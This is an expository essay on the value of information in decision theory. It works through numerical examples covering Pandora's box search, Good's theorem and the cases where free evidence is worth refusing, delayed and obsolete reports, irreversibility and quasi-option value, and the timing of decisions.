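c = E[max(x − z, 0)]

A box's reservation value, z, is the prize that would make a searcher who already held it indifferent between stopping and paying to open the box. Pandora should open the boxes in order of z, highest first, and stop as soon as her best prize exceeds the reservation values of all the boxes still closed.

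His example is a research department that could develop either of two technologies. Here it is without the development times and interest rate that he included:

| Box | Prize | Average prize | Cost of opening | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 55 or 100, equally likely | 77.5 | 15 | 70 |
| Omega | 240 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 | 48 | 20 | 140 |

For alpha, 15 = 0.5 × (100 − z) gives z = 70. For omega, 20 = 0.2 × (240 − z) gives z = 140. The department should open omega first because its z is higher, even though alpha has a higher average prize, a lower cost and less risk. If omega contains 240, the department stops searching. If omega is empty, the department opens alpha. The expected payoff is −20 + 0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × (77.5 − 15) = 78.

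Starting with alpha gives only 75. Even a prize of 100 is below omega's reservation value, so the department would always open omega too and pay for both boxes. Starting with omega saves alpha's cost of 15 one time in five, which accounts for the difference of 3.

Prizes below z don't affect the reservation value, because the only reason to open a box now rather than later is that it might end the search. Omega's bad outcome could be worth 100 instead of 0 and its reservation value would still be 140. A wider spread of prizes can raise the reservation value, so long shots often come first. If a box contains R with probability p and otherwise nothing, then z = R − c/p. When R is the same for all boxes, the searcher should start with the highest probability of success per unit of cost, which is also the classic rule for finding a lost object.

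Weitzman proved the rule by showing that swapping a box with a lower reservation value for one with a higher value never hurts. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) explains a later proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that makes it easier to see why the rule works. By the definition of z, the cost of a box equals the expected part of its prize above z. Pandora therefore does as well on average as she would if boxes were free to open but each prize were capped at z, provided she always keeps a prize above the cap. If she sometimes passes one up, she does worse. No strategy can therefore beat the expected highest capped prize, and Weitzman's rule achieves it because it stops at any prize above its box's cap. In the example, the capped prizes are 55 or 70 for alpha and 0 or 140 for omega, so the expected highest one is 0.2 × 140 + 0.8 × 62.5 = 78, the same as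 before.

### What breaks the rule

The rule is simple because of several assumptions, and Weitzman warned that it does not readily generalise.

- Pandora can open as many boxes as she likes. If the department could develop only one technology, it should choose alpha, which nets 62.5 alone, over omega, which nets 28.
- The prizes are independent. Suppose omega can contain 240 only when alpha contains 100, with each box's own probabilities unchanged. Starting with alpha now gives 80.5 and starting with omega 73.5, because alpha's prize shows whether omega is worth opening.
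- She must open a box before taking its prize. If the department could adopt alpha without developing it first, it should do so when omega is empty. That gives 90 instead of 78, because once alpha is the only option left, finding out its exact value is worth nothing.
- She keeps only the best prize. Olszewski and Weber, in *A More General Pandora Rule?*, point out that the rule does not cover payoffs that depend on all the prizes found.
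- She can go back to an earlier prize. If she loses every prize she passes up, simple threshold rules still guarantee at least half of the best possible payoff.

The most studied case is the one in which the searcher may take a box without opening it. Doval (2018), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, showed that the best order of opening and time to stop can then differ from Weitzman's. Finding the best plan in this case is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all large cases efficiently. But Beyhaghi and Cai report that the searcher can always get at least 80% of the best payoff with a plan that fixes in advance the order and which boxes to open before taking them.

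The three launch tests violate the independence assumption because they all concern the same product, so no fixed number assigned to each test can rank them. If a draw from the success-revealing test gives no signal, the best next test is the failure-revealing one. If that test then gives no alarm, the best next test may be the success-revealing one again.

### Why looking one step ahead can fail

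Weitzman's reservation values come from a calculation that looks only one box ahead. A similar shortcut for other problems is to choose, after each result, the test one would run if it had to be the last. Chernoff notes that investigators often used this shortcut, in medical diagnosis for example, and that it seemed to give satisfactory results, although hardly anyone had compared it with the best procedure.

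In the launch example, the shortcut lowers the company's net from 41.5 to 40.3. After one silent success-revealing draw, the company's belief in success is 0.286. A failure-revealing draw could at best bring it back to 0.5, where launching is no better than dropping, so it has no value as a last test. A company that looks one step ahead therefore runs the success-revealing test again, and continues until it has had four silent draws.

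Looking one step ahead can also lose the whole gain. Suppose a laboratory has run a blind trial of the new product against its main competitor, labelling them X and Y by a coin toss, and that the product will succeed if and only if it won. One envelope contains the winner's label and another contains the new product's label. Either envelope alone leaves the company's belief at 0.5, but together they reveal the state and are worth 50. At 3 per envelope, the company should buy both and net 44, more than it could get from any of the launch tests. If it looks only one step ahead, it buys neither, because neither is worth anything alone.

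*When are signals complements or substitutes?* (Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer, 2013) calls two signals *complements* if, in every decision problem, each becomes more valuable when the other is available, and *substitutes* if each becomes less valuable. The two envelopes are complements, and two copies of the same report are substitutes. Many pairs are neither, because the definitions must hold in every decision problem. In the launch decision, for example, at a prior of 0.9 each of two balanced tests is valuable only with the other, but at a prior of 0.5 the second is redundant. Börgers and colleagues show how to test for either property with a Blackwell comparison of two artificial signals built from the original pair.

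Whether two signals are complements or substitutes also depends on prior beliefs. Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis (2018), in *Optimal and Myopic Information Acquisition*, consider someone who wants to know θ₁ and can observe noisy signals of θ₁ + θ₂ and of θ₂. If the two unknowns are independent, the signals are complements, because learning θ₂ lets the person subtract it from the sum. If the person believes the unknowns are equal, the signals are substitutes, because either one gives information about θ₁. They also give conditions under which looking only one step ahead is optimal for normally distributed signals.

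Outside those conditions, the mistake can last forever. In 2020, Annie Liang and Xiaosheng Mu studied researchers who arrive one after another, each choosing one source and inheriting all earlier results. They found that the researchers can fall into a *learning trap*, in which they keep using slow sources when a faster combination is available. Wang explains that a complementary set in this model consists of sources that are jointly needed to identify the state in the long run.

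Here is a simple trap. Researchers want to estimate a quantity with a prior variance of 1, and each takes one reading. They have three options:

- a crude instrument with no bias and a noise variance of 10
- a precise instrument with a noise variance of 1 and an unknown constant bias, whose prior variance is 100
- a calibration run, which measures the bias of the precise instrument with a noise variance of 1

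A researcher who uses the precise instrument without any calibration faces a total noise variance of 101, ten times that of the crude one. A calibration run by itself gives no information about the quantity. Every researcher therefore uses the crude instrument, and since nobody ever calibrates the precise one, the next researcher faces the same comparison. After 100 crude readings, the variance of the estimate is 0.091. With 50 precise readings and 50 calibration runs, it would be 0.038. Even a single researcher who could take two readings would calibrate the precise instrument and then use it, since that reduces the variance to 0.67, compared with 0.83 for two crude readings.

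Chernoff describes two partial remedies for short-sighted choice. One is to look two steps ahead, which is enough for the envelopes and the instruments. It fails if the laboratory splits the key to the labels between two envelopes, so that the company needs three. The other is to check whether repeating a single experiment some number of times would be worth the price. This helps when one balanced test is worthless but several are worth their price, as at a prior of 0.9. It doesn't help with the envelopes, because rereading one reveals nothing new.

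## 1967 onwards: when free information is worth refusing

In every problem so far, the only good reason to turn down a test was its price, because the value of information was never negative. The value is sure not to be negative only for certain kinds of decision-makers in certain kinds of situations.

### Good's theorem

The British statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967, in a three-page note answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had posed ten years earlier. Ayer was attacking a theory on which probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence. Suppose the probability that a horse called Eclipse will win is one number given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact and many others. On this theory both numbers are correct, so Ayer asked why anyone should prefer to bet on the second.

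Good replied that a person who gathers the extra evidence and uses it can expect to do at least as well. Write f(a, s) for what action a contributes to the expected payoff through signal s:

f(a, s) = sum over states of P(state) × P(s | state) × payoff of a in that state

Then

sum over s of [ max over a of f(a, s) ] ≥ max over a of [ sum over s of f(a, s) ]

The left side is the expected payoff from seeing the signal and then acting, and the right side is the expected payoff from acting at once. The inequality holds because the action that is best without the signal is still available after every signal. The left side is strictly larger if some signal that could occur would make another action better. With the balanced test at a prior of 0.7, launching contributes 50 to the expected payoff through a favourable result and −10 through an unfavourable one, while dropping contributes 0. The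 left side is therefore 50 + 0 = 50 and the right side is 50 − 10 = 40.

Ayer had asked about using the evidence one already has, not about collecting more. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) reports that Good answered that looking at one's own records is also an observation, and usually costs almost nothing. Torsell also describes earlier versions of Good's result. Frank Ramsey proved something similar in a two-page note that the philosopher Brian Skyrms found in a Cambridge archive in 1986. Janina Hosiasson, a Warsaw logician, published a version in 1931, and Leonard Savage proved the theorem independently in 1954.

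The theorem assumes that:

- the evidence costs nothing and causes no delay;
- the decider has a single prior, updates it by Bayes' rule and maximises expected payoff;
- learning does not itself change the state or the payoffs;
- nobody else reacts to what the decider learns.

A cost or a delay reduces the gain from learning, and the decider can weigh either against that gain. Without the other assumptions, the gain itself can be negative.

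### Misread evidence

Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives an example with a handkerchief that is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. Its owner will truthfully say "rose or teal" if it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. Either way, a listener who only rules out the excluded colour will raise the probability of teal from 1/3 to 1/2. The listener can then take a bet that wins 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise. The bet has an expected payoff of −1/3 before the answer and 1/2 after it. The listener would decline the bet without asking but will always take it after asking, and so expects beforehand to lose 1/3 by asking.

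A listener who knows how the owner chooses the answers can do better, because "teal or ochre" then proves that the handkerchief is ochre. The expected payoff from betting only after the other answer is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. The trouble comes from considering only what the answer states and ignoring how the owner chose it. Good's theorem requires the possible pieces of evidence to form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true in each state. Here both answers are true if the handkerchief is teal.

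Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* argues that reason can require people to refuse free and relevant evidence when they are not certain that they will update correctly. Suppose the company fears that its managers will read the balanced test backwards, launching after an unfavourable result and dropping the product after a favourable one. At a prior of 0.7, that would give −10 instead of 50, so the company should refuse the test if the chance of this mistake is above one in six.

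### Beliefs that no single probability describes

Someone with very little evidence may be unwilling to name a single probability, and can instead represent the belief by a set of probabilities. A common rule for acting on such a set, called Γ-maximin, is to choose the action whose lowest expected payoff over the set is highest. In a 2008 study of exceptions to Good's theorem, Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld showed that people who follow this rule may pay to avoid information.

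Suppose the company's prior is exactly 0.7 and a stranger offers a free opinion of the product. The stranger is right with the same probability in either state, but the company knows only that this probability is between 0.2 and 0.8. Whether the opinion is favourable or unfavourable, the probability of success could then be anything from 0.368 to 0.903. Statisticians call this *dilation*, which means that every possible result of an observation widens the range of probabilities. Launching at the bottom of that range would lose money on average, so a company that follows Γ-maximin drops the product after either opinion and gets 0. Without the opinion, it would have launched and expected to earn 40. It should therefore be willing to pay up to 40 to avoid hearing the opinion.

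Grünwald and Halpern argue in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that ignoring information can be better in such cases, even when it is relevant. A company that assigned a single probability to each level of the stranger's accuracy, spread evenly around an accuracy of 0.5, would not have the problem, because it would learn nothing from the opinion and launch as planned.

Another exception involves infinitely many possibilities. Some theories allow a person to treat every whole number as equally likely, which requires probabilities that add up correctly only for finite collections. Suppose someone picks two numbers in this way and offers a bet that wins 1 if the second is larger and loses 2 if it is smaller. By symmetry the bet has an expected payoff of −0.5, so the bettor should refuse it. But once the bettor sees the first number, whatever it is, only finitely many numbers are smaller and infinitely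 many are larger, so the second is almost certain to be larger. The bettor will therefore always accept after looking, and should prefer to refuse the bet without looking.

### Fear of the worst outcome

The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a decision rule that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), she showed that people who weigh risk in this way can rationally decline free evidence. Her rule starts from the worst payoff and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by r(probability of getting at least that improvement). If r(x) = x, the result is the ordinary expected payoff. If r(x) = x², improvements count for less, and launching at belief p is worth

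−100 + 200p²

At a prior of 0.9, launching is worth 62. Suppose the company can run the balanced test for free. An unfavourable result lowers its belief to 0.692, where launching is worth −4, so it would drop the product. The next table compares this test with the failure-revealing one.

| Free test (prior 0.9) | Chance of +100 | Chance of 0 | Chance of −100 | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
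| None | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 62 |
| Balanced | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 47.9 |
| Failure-revealing | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 73.2 |

The company should pay up to 14 to avoid the balanced test, which would stop 18 good launches in a hundred to prevent 8 bad ones. An ordinary maximiser of expected payoff would be indifferent to this test, since it would launch whatever the result. Both would welcome the failure-revealing test, since its alarm is never wrong. This fits *Can it be Rational to have Faith?* (Buchak, 2012), which finds that refusing evidence is most likely to be rational when the decider is already confident and the possible evidence against the plan would be inconclusive.

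Other rules that depart from expected utility have the same difficulty. Savage's *sure-thing principle* holds that someone who would prefer one option whether they learned that a statement was true or that it was false should prefer that option without learning which. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, report a proof by Peter Wakker that every rule that violates the principle recommends refusing free evidence in some decision problem.

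Their example adapts a choice devised by the economist Maurice Allais. A person with one of 100 tickets can take a certain $1,000, or a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11, and $1,000 on the rest. With r(x) = x², the gamble is worth about $990 to the person, who therefore takes the certain $1,000. If the person first learned that the ticket was one of the first eleven, the gamble would be worth $1,653 and the person would switch to it. If the ticket was one of the others, both options would pay $1,000. Finding out which group the ticket is in therefore leads to the same payoffs as choosing the gamble, so the person would rather not find out.

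### Whether the fault lies in the rule

One response is to treat these results as objections to the rival rules. If a decision rule would have someone pay to remain ignorant before an important choice, that is a reason to doubt the rule. *Can free evidence be bad?* finds both this objection and the case for imprecise beliefs compelling, but shows that they conflict under the plausible rules for acting on such beliefs.

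Buchak instead accepts that refusing free evidence can be rational. True evidence can still lead someone away from the action that would have turned out best. For an expected-payoff maximiser, the chance of being led to a better action always outweighs this risk, but Buchak thinks a person may rationally care more about the risk. Her main application is faith. A husband who has faith in his wife does not open an envelope that would show whether she had been unfaithful, because he has committed himself to trusting her whatever it contains. An expected-payoff maximiser would strictly prefer not to look only if looking had some disadvantage of its own, such as delay, but under Buchak's rule that preference can be rational even when looking is free.

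Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that even someone who cares only about having an accurate belief should sometimes avoid evidence, if they weigh the risk of inaccuracy as Buchak's rule allows. This counts against defending the husband's choice on practical grounds while faulting him as a seeker of truth. They leave open whether their argument shows that avoiding evidence can be respectable or that this attitude to risk is irrational.

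In all the cases so far, the decider expects to act later on a judgement that they reject now. The company refuses the balanced test at 0.9 because it knows that it would drop the product after a bad result, and it currently thinks that would be a mistake. If it could commit to launching regardless, it would have no reason to refuse the test. Some philosophers hold that rational people do stick to such plans, which is called *resolute choice*. Campbell-Moore and Salow note that this rescues the theorem somewhat trivially, because the company can always plan to ignore the result. The more serious objection to the rival rules is therefore that they bring people into conflict with their later selves, and refusing information is one consequence of that.

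### Learning that changes the problem

Even a Bayesian who maximises expected payoff should refuse evidence if getting it does enough damage. A quick test may destroy the only sample and prevent a better one. A wife may be hurt that her husband opened the envelope. Knowledge can also be unpleasant in itself. *Uncertainty and Denial* (Pierson and Goodman, 2014) mentions people who would rather not learn that someone else paid less for the same purchase. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the theorem's conclusion plainly false as a general claim and turns to what its proof presupposes.

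One assumption is that the decider's action is not evidence about the state. Suppose a predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if they foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing if they foresaw that you would also take the $1,000 lying next to it. *Evidential decision theory*, which ranks actions by how good the news of each would be, recommends taking only the box, with an expected payoff of $990,000. But if you look inside first, the theory recommends taking the $1,000 as well, whatever you see, because you already know the contents. The predictor will probably have foreseen this, so looking first has an expected payoff of only $11,000.

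Pettigrew reports a proof by Michael Nielsen that, among theories of this general type, only certain forms of causal decision theory always value free evidence. Those theories rank actions by what the actions would cause. They recommend taking both the box and the $1,000 whether or not you look, so looking does no harm.

### News that destroys insurance

In *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that news can be worth a great deal to one person and nothing to a community. He asked how much a community of identical people should pay an outsider to tell them all which future state will occur. If they can only trade goods that already exist, they should pay nothing, because the news does not create more goods and identical people have no reason to trade with one another.

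When people face different risks, public news can make them all worse off. Suppose half of a region's farmers live in the hills and half in the valley. In a wet year each hill farmer harvests 100 and each valley farmer nothing, and in a dry year the reverse happens. Wet and dry years are equally likely, and each farmer's utility is the square root of the amount they end up with, a standard way to represent risk aversion. If the farmers agree in advance to share their harvests equally, each gets 50 every year, which gives a utility of 7.07.

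If a perfect forecast reaches everyone before they make the agreement, the farmers who will have a harvest have no reason to share it. Before the forecast, each farmer therefore faces an even chance of 100 or 0, which has an average utility of 5, the same as a certain harvest of 25. To prevent the announcement, every farmer would give up as much as half of the 50 they would get by sharing.

A single farmer who got the forecast secretly would gain from it. A hill farmer who knew the year would be dry could trade a claim to a wet-year harvest for an equal claim to a dry-year one, and so have 100 whether the year was wet or dry. That farmer would pay up to 50 for the forecast, although it adds nothing to the total harvest.

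A forecast that arrives after the farmers have made a binding agreement does no harm. Schlee later proved, in *The value of information in efficient risk-sharing arrangements* (2001), that better public information makes everyone worse off if the economy's demand is the same as that of one imaginary person who owns all its wealth. That person would be indifferent to the information, so an economist who used them to represent everyone would miss the harm.

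News can also help people protect themselves, for instance if the farmers could plant a different crop before a dry year. *The Two Faces of Information* combines the two effects in one model and finds conditions under which market insurance protects people better. Public information is then undesirable even if free and precise.

### Being known to know

In a game, a player can lose by becoming better informed if the other players know about it. Suppose the company owns a design that is equally likely to be good or worthless. A good design is worth 100 to the company and 120 to any of several competing buyers. If nobody knows which it is, the buyers bid the price up to 60 and the company sells.

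If the buyers know that the company has had the design appraised, they expect the company to sell for 60 only when the design is worthless. To buy good designs too, they would have to pay at least 100 for something worth 60 to them on average. Nobody bids, and the company keeps the design, which is worth 50 to it on average. A secret appraisal would be worth having, because the company could keep a good design and sell a worthless one for 60.

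| Who learns whether the design is good | Company's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 |
| The company, in secret | 80 |
| The company, and the buyers know that it has | 50 |
| Everyone | 60 |

The theorem applies if the buyers' offers are fixed. It fails here because the offers depend on what the buyers think the company knows, so the appraisal changes the payoffs.

The rule that more information is never worse therefore holds for one Bayesian facing a fixed problem, and Blackwell's ranking of sources has the same limits. In the table, one perfect appraisal is worth 20, −10 or 0 depending on who knows of it. A company that must buy openly should prefer no source to a perfect one whose results only it can see. The proof that a dominant source is at least as valuable as a weaker one assumes that the decider can imitate the weaker source by ignoring or blurring part of the signal. The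 company could promise to ignore its appraisal and sell for 60 regardless, but the buyers would have no reason to believe it.

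## 1969 onwards: waiting for a better report or acting now

Good's theorem assumes that evidence arrives without delay, but a better report often takes longer, and a decider may have to choose between a rough answer now and a good one later. The economist Jacob Marschak made this choice part of the theory. Marschak (1969), in *Economics of Information Systems*, gave every source a delay as well as a cost and a set of signal probabilities. He multiplied the payoff of the final action by dⁿ, where n is the delay and d is a *discount constant* of at most 1, the worth of a payoff one period from now as a fraction of its worth today. The decider pays for the source at the start, so the cost is not discounted. A free source that reports after n periods therefore has the value

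dⁿ × [sum over signals of P(s) × V(p(s))] − V(p)

### Impatience

Suppose the payoffs of the launch shrink by 10% for each month the company waits, so d = 0.9. The company can run the balanced test today or order a perfect report that takes some months. At a prior of 0.5, an immediate perfect report would be worth 50. A report that takes four months is worth 50 × 0.9⁴ = 32.8, more than the 30 from the balanced test. If the report takes five months, it is worth only 29.5, so the company should run the test.

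| Prior | Balanced test today | Perfect report today | Longest delay worth accepting | Payoff at that delay | Payoff one month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 30 | 10 months | 10.5 | 9.4 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 50 | 4 months | 32.8 | 29.5 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 70 | 3 months | 51.0 | 45.9 |

At each of these priors, the perfect report would give 20 more than the balanced test if both came today. The limits differ because delay shrinks the whole payoff, including the part that the company could have had without any information. At 0.7, the company can earn 40 by launching untested today. Without the balanced test, it should wait at most five months for the perfect report, because after six months the report would give only 37.2. At 0.3, an untested product is not worth launching, so a company without the balanced test loses nothing by waiting, however long the report takes.

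The company can also use both sources. Suppose the prior is 0.5 and the perfect report is five months away. After a favourable balanced test, launching at once gives 60, while waiting would give 80 × 0.59 = 47.2. After an unfavourable one, dropping the product gives 0, while waiting gives 20 × 0.59 = 11.8. The best plan is to launch after a favourable test and wait for the report after an unfavourable one, which gives 35.9 on average.

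### Obsolescence

Marschak's other reason why delay lowers the value of a report is *obsolescence*, meaning that the state may change before the decider acts. He thought obsolescence could matter more than impatience where it applies.

Suppose demand for the product is either strong or weak, and has a 10% chance of switching each month. A perfect report on last month's demand is right about this month's with probability 0.9. For a two-month-old report, the probability is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and for a three-month-old report it is 0.756. At a prior of 0.5 and with no discounting, these reports are worth 40, 32 and 25.6, compared with 50 for a fresh one. Each month of age reduces the value by 20%, twice as much as a 10% discount does, because a switch from strong to weak demand can both remove the gain from a launch and cause a loss.

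Marschak proved that newer reports are better when the reports are perfect and the environment is *Markov*, meaning that once someone knows the latest state, earlier states do not help to predict the next one. Under these conditions, a report with a shorter delay Blackwell dominates one with a longer delay.

The proof shows that the older report is a garbling of the newer one. In the demand example, the state three months ago is related to today's state only through the states in between. Someone who knows the state one month ago can therefore simulate a three-month-old report by reversing that state with probability 0.18, the chance that demand differs between dates two months apart. The chance of reversal does not depend on today's state, and the simulated report is right with probability 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.756, the same as a real one.

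If the reports are imperfect, an old one can be better than a new one. In Marschak's example, a detailed two-year-old survey is more useful than a less detailed one made today. In the demand example, a perfect report from two months ago is worth 32 and a balanced test of today's demand is worth 30.

The theorem can also fail if the environment is not Markov. Marschak imagines someone in a Catholic country who is deciding on a Thursday where to eat next Sunday. Restaurants there serve much the same food every Sunday and much the same food every Friday, but Sunday's menu differs from Friday's. Next Sunday's menu would be the most useful to see. If it isn't available, last Sunday's menu is a better guide than this Friday's, even though by the time of the meal it will be seven days old and Friday's only two.

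### Steps that cannot be undone

Marschak pointed out that the decision at each date can combine an ordinary action with a choice of what to observe next, so people can earn while they wait for better information. But some actions remove options that the next observation might make attractive.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied this problem for natural land, which often cannot be restored once developed. They found that the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for leaving the land alone, even though waiting has a cost. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year.

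Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, set out the argument in a two-period model. In an example with that structure, a planner can drain a wetland now, drain it later or leave it alone. Draining it now earns 10 in the first period. In the second period, drained land brings a gain of 50 with probability 0.6 or a loss of 40 with probability 0.4, depending on how valuable the lost wetland turns out to be. The planner will learn which just before the second period.

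| Plan | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Drain now | 10 + 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 40 = 24 |
| Wait, then decide without having learned anything | 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 40 = 14 |
| Wait, then drain only if it brings a gain | 0.6 × 50 = 30 |

A planner who overlooks the prospect of learning values draining the wetland now at 24 and waiting at 14, so drains it now. With learning included, waiting is worth 30, so waiting is better. The 16 by which the planner undervalues waiting is the *quasi-option value*. A tax of 16 on draining now would lead the same planner to the right choice, because draining would then be worth 8, less than the 14 from waiting.

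If draining now earned 20 instead of 10, the total would be 34 and the planner should go ahead. Arrow and Fisher had said that an irreversible action can still be the right one. Fisher and Hanemann repeated this in reply to the economist A. M. Freeman, who had confused the quasi-option value, which is never negative, with the net advantage of preserving the land, which can be negative.

The quasi-option value also differs from the value of information. A planner who could not learn would drain now and get 24, so information is worth 30 − 24 = 6 here, not 16. *Information and the concept of option value* shows that the two are distinct but that the value of information bounds the quasi-option value. The option value in investment theory, associated with Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, compares a plan that allows waiting with a choice to invest now or never, and equals 6 here. *What's the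 Option?* (Traeger, 2013) explains how it differs from the quasi-option value.

The case for waiting is weaker if the planner can learn only by acting. An oil company, for example, may have to drill before it knows whether a field is worth exploiting. Suppose the planner could learn the effect of draining the whole wetland only by draining a tenth of it first. Draining a tenth now and the rest only after good news gives 1 + 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 4 = 29.4, compared with 24 for draining everything at once and 14 for waiting. Fisher and Hanemann agree that this kind of learning favours some development, but they argue that people usually learn about environmental costs from separate research, such as studies of the medicinal properties of plants. The best amount of development also depends on how quickly further development stops yielding new information.

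Being able to reverse a decision reduces the need to learn beforehand. Xu, Zariphopoulou and Zhang (2025), in *Decision Making under Costly Sequential Information Acquisition*, consider a buyer choosing between a familiar product and a new one of unknown quality. The buyer can pay to study the new product before buying it, then learns about it more accurately by using it, and can exchange it for the familiar one for a fee. They find that the option to return the product reduces the effort spent studying it first. A low fee leads to an earlier choice, and a high fee makes the buyer more inclined to choose the familiar product.

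In the launch example, at a prior of 0.7, the balanced test is worth 10 if a failed launch costs 100. If the company could quickly withdraw a failed product and lose only 20, it would launch whenever the probability of success was above 1/6. An unfavourable result on the balanced test lowers that probability only to 0.368, so the company would launch whatever the result and the test would be worth nothing.

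### When the prospect of learning does not favour waiting

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, asked whether the prospect of better information always makes people keep more options open. In his general model, a person makes a choice x, sees a signal and then makes another choice. Let J(x, belief) be the best expected payoff after choosing x and reaching a given belief. The slope of J in x is the amount that a little more x adds to this payoff. Epstein proved that a more informative signal raises the best x if this slope is convex in belief and lowers the best x if the slope is concave. This is because a more informative signal spreads out the beliefs the person might reach, which raises the average of any convex function and lowers the average of any concave one.

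If the first choice is whether to take a completely irreversible step or wait, better information never makes the step more attractive. The step leaves nothing to decide later, so better information doesn't change its expected payoff, while the expected payoff from waiting either rises or stays the same.

The same holds for a planner who can turn farmland into highways but not back. An additional acre of farmland kept today is useful later only if the planner then wants it, so its worth at each belief is the larger of zero and a linear function. This function is convex, so the planner paves less today when a better signal is coming. But a better signal doesn't change today's decision if the improvement only distinguishes between messages that would all lead the planner to keep the remaining farmland.

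The effect of better information on saving is less clear-cut. In Epstein's model, a person divides their wealth between consumption in three periods and learns something about the return on their second investment before making it. Better information gives them a reason to save more now, so that they have more to invest when they learn it. But it also improves their future prospects, which gives them a reason to consume more now. The result depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly the benefit of additional consumption falls as consumption rises. The prospect of better information increases saving if relative risk aversion is below 1, reduces it if it is above 1, and has no effect if it equals 1.

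The effect can be small. Suppose the first investment just returns the money, the second is equally likely to halve or double it, and the saver does not discount the future. With a relative risk aversion of 0.5, the prospect of learning the second return in advance raises first-period saving from 68.0% of wealth to 68.6%. With a risk aversion of 2, it lowers saving from 67.9% to 67.6%.

Epstein's other ambiguous case is a firm that orders machines first and hires workers after getting news about the price of its product. If workers can easily replace machines, more accurate news leads the firm to order fewer machines, and otherwise it orders more. The dividing line is an elasticity of substitution between machines and workers of 1/(1 − μ), where μ is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more of both. If μ is 0.5, the dividing line is 2.

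Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the firm is not a real exception, because ordering fewer machines does not always leave it more flexible. They ask instead whether better information moves the first choice closer to the most flexible one, and find that it does for the firm. They regard the remaining exceptions as special and probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. In Epstein's model, this means relative risk aversion above 1, which economists often assume, so the exception may not be rare for saving.

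### Choosing the right moment

In all these examples, waiting reduces a payoff or preserves an option. Sometimes the decision is when to act, and waiting to learn the best moment can mean missing it. Kao, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Timing decisions as the next frontier for collective intelligence*, point out that an animal choosing between places can often inspect them and then return to the best, whereas an animal choosing when to migrate cannot go back to a time that has passed. Timing errors also tend to be worse in one direction than the other. An animal that flees from a predator too early loses some feeding time, but one that flees too late may die.

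Their first model concerns animals feeding in an estuary that they must leave before the tide strands them. An animal that leaves at time t has fitness

t − e^t / 20

which is highest at t = 3.0, where it equals 2. Suppose the animal misjudges the time by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. If it aims for 3.0, its average fitness is −4.4, because late departures are so costly. Its best aim is 1.0, which gives an average fitness of 0. If it could halve the error, it should aim for 2.5, and its fitness would rise to 1.5. Better information about the time is therefore useful partly because it allows the animal to stay longer. In simulations of groups that leave once half the members have signalled, larger groups can aim closer to 3.0 because the errors of individuals partly cancel out.

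Kao and colleagues also simulated animals that keep collecting estimates of the best time to act, which averaged 21 steps with a standard deviation of 5. As the animals spent longer collecting estimates, the error fell at first and then rose, because even a precise estimate is useless once the best time has passed. The best point to stop was before step 21, and it came earlier for larger groups. When animals were choosing a place instead of a time, spending longer on estimates always reduced the error.

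### Deadlines and events that arrive first

The risk of losing the opportunity can have the same effect as impatience. If a competitor has a 10% chance each month of taking the whole market, leaving the company with 0, each month of delay cuts the company's expected payoff from launching by 10%. The limits of four months at a prior of 0.5 and three months at 0.7 therefore apply here too. With a fixed deadline, delay doesn't reduce the expected payoff until the deadline, and a report that arrives afterwards is worth nothing, however accurate.

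If the risk depends on the state, a period in which nothing happens is evidence about the state. Suppose competitors enter only markets in which the product would succeed, again with a 10% chance each month. If the company's prior probability of success is 0.7, it falls to 0.605 after four months without a competitor and below 0.5 after nine. At that point, a company that would have launched at the beginning should drop the product.

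Alaa and van der Schaar (2016), in *Balancing Suspense and Surprise*, built a general model of this kind for cases such as hospital staff deciding when to order tests for a patient whose condition may suddenly worsen. The decider must predict whether an adverse event is coming, and each observation carries a penalty. A prediction made in time incurs a penalty for delay, plus another if it is wrong. If the event comes first, the decider instead incurs a penalty for missing the deadline.

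While nothing happens and the decider makes no observations, their belief that an event is coming falls along a path they can calculate in advance. Because no new information arrives in the meantime, they can schedule the next observation as soon as they receive the last one. To choose the best interval, they weigh how much the next observation is likely to change their belief against the risk that the event occurs first.

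Alaa and van der Schaar also conclude, mistakenly, that belief in the event falls on average over time. Suppose the belief is 0.5 and, if the event is coming, it has a 20% chance of occurring today. There is a 0.1 probability that it occurs and the belief jumps to 1, and a 0.9 probability that it doesn't and the belief drops to 0.444. The average is still 0.5, as Bayes' rule requires. The belief falls steadily only on the paths where nothing happens, which can make waiting seem safer than it is.

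### Learning on the way to a reward

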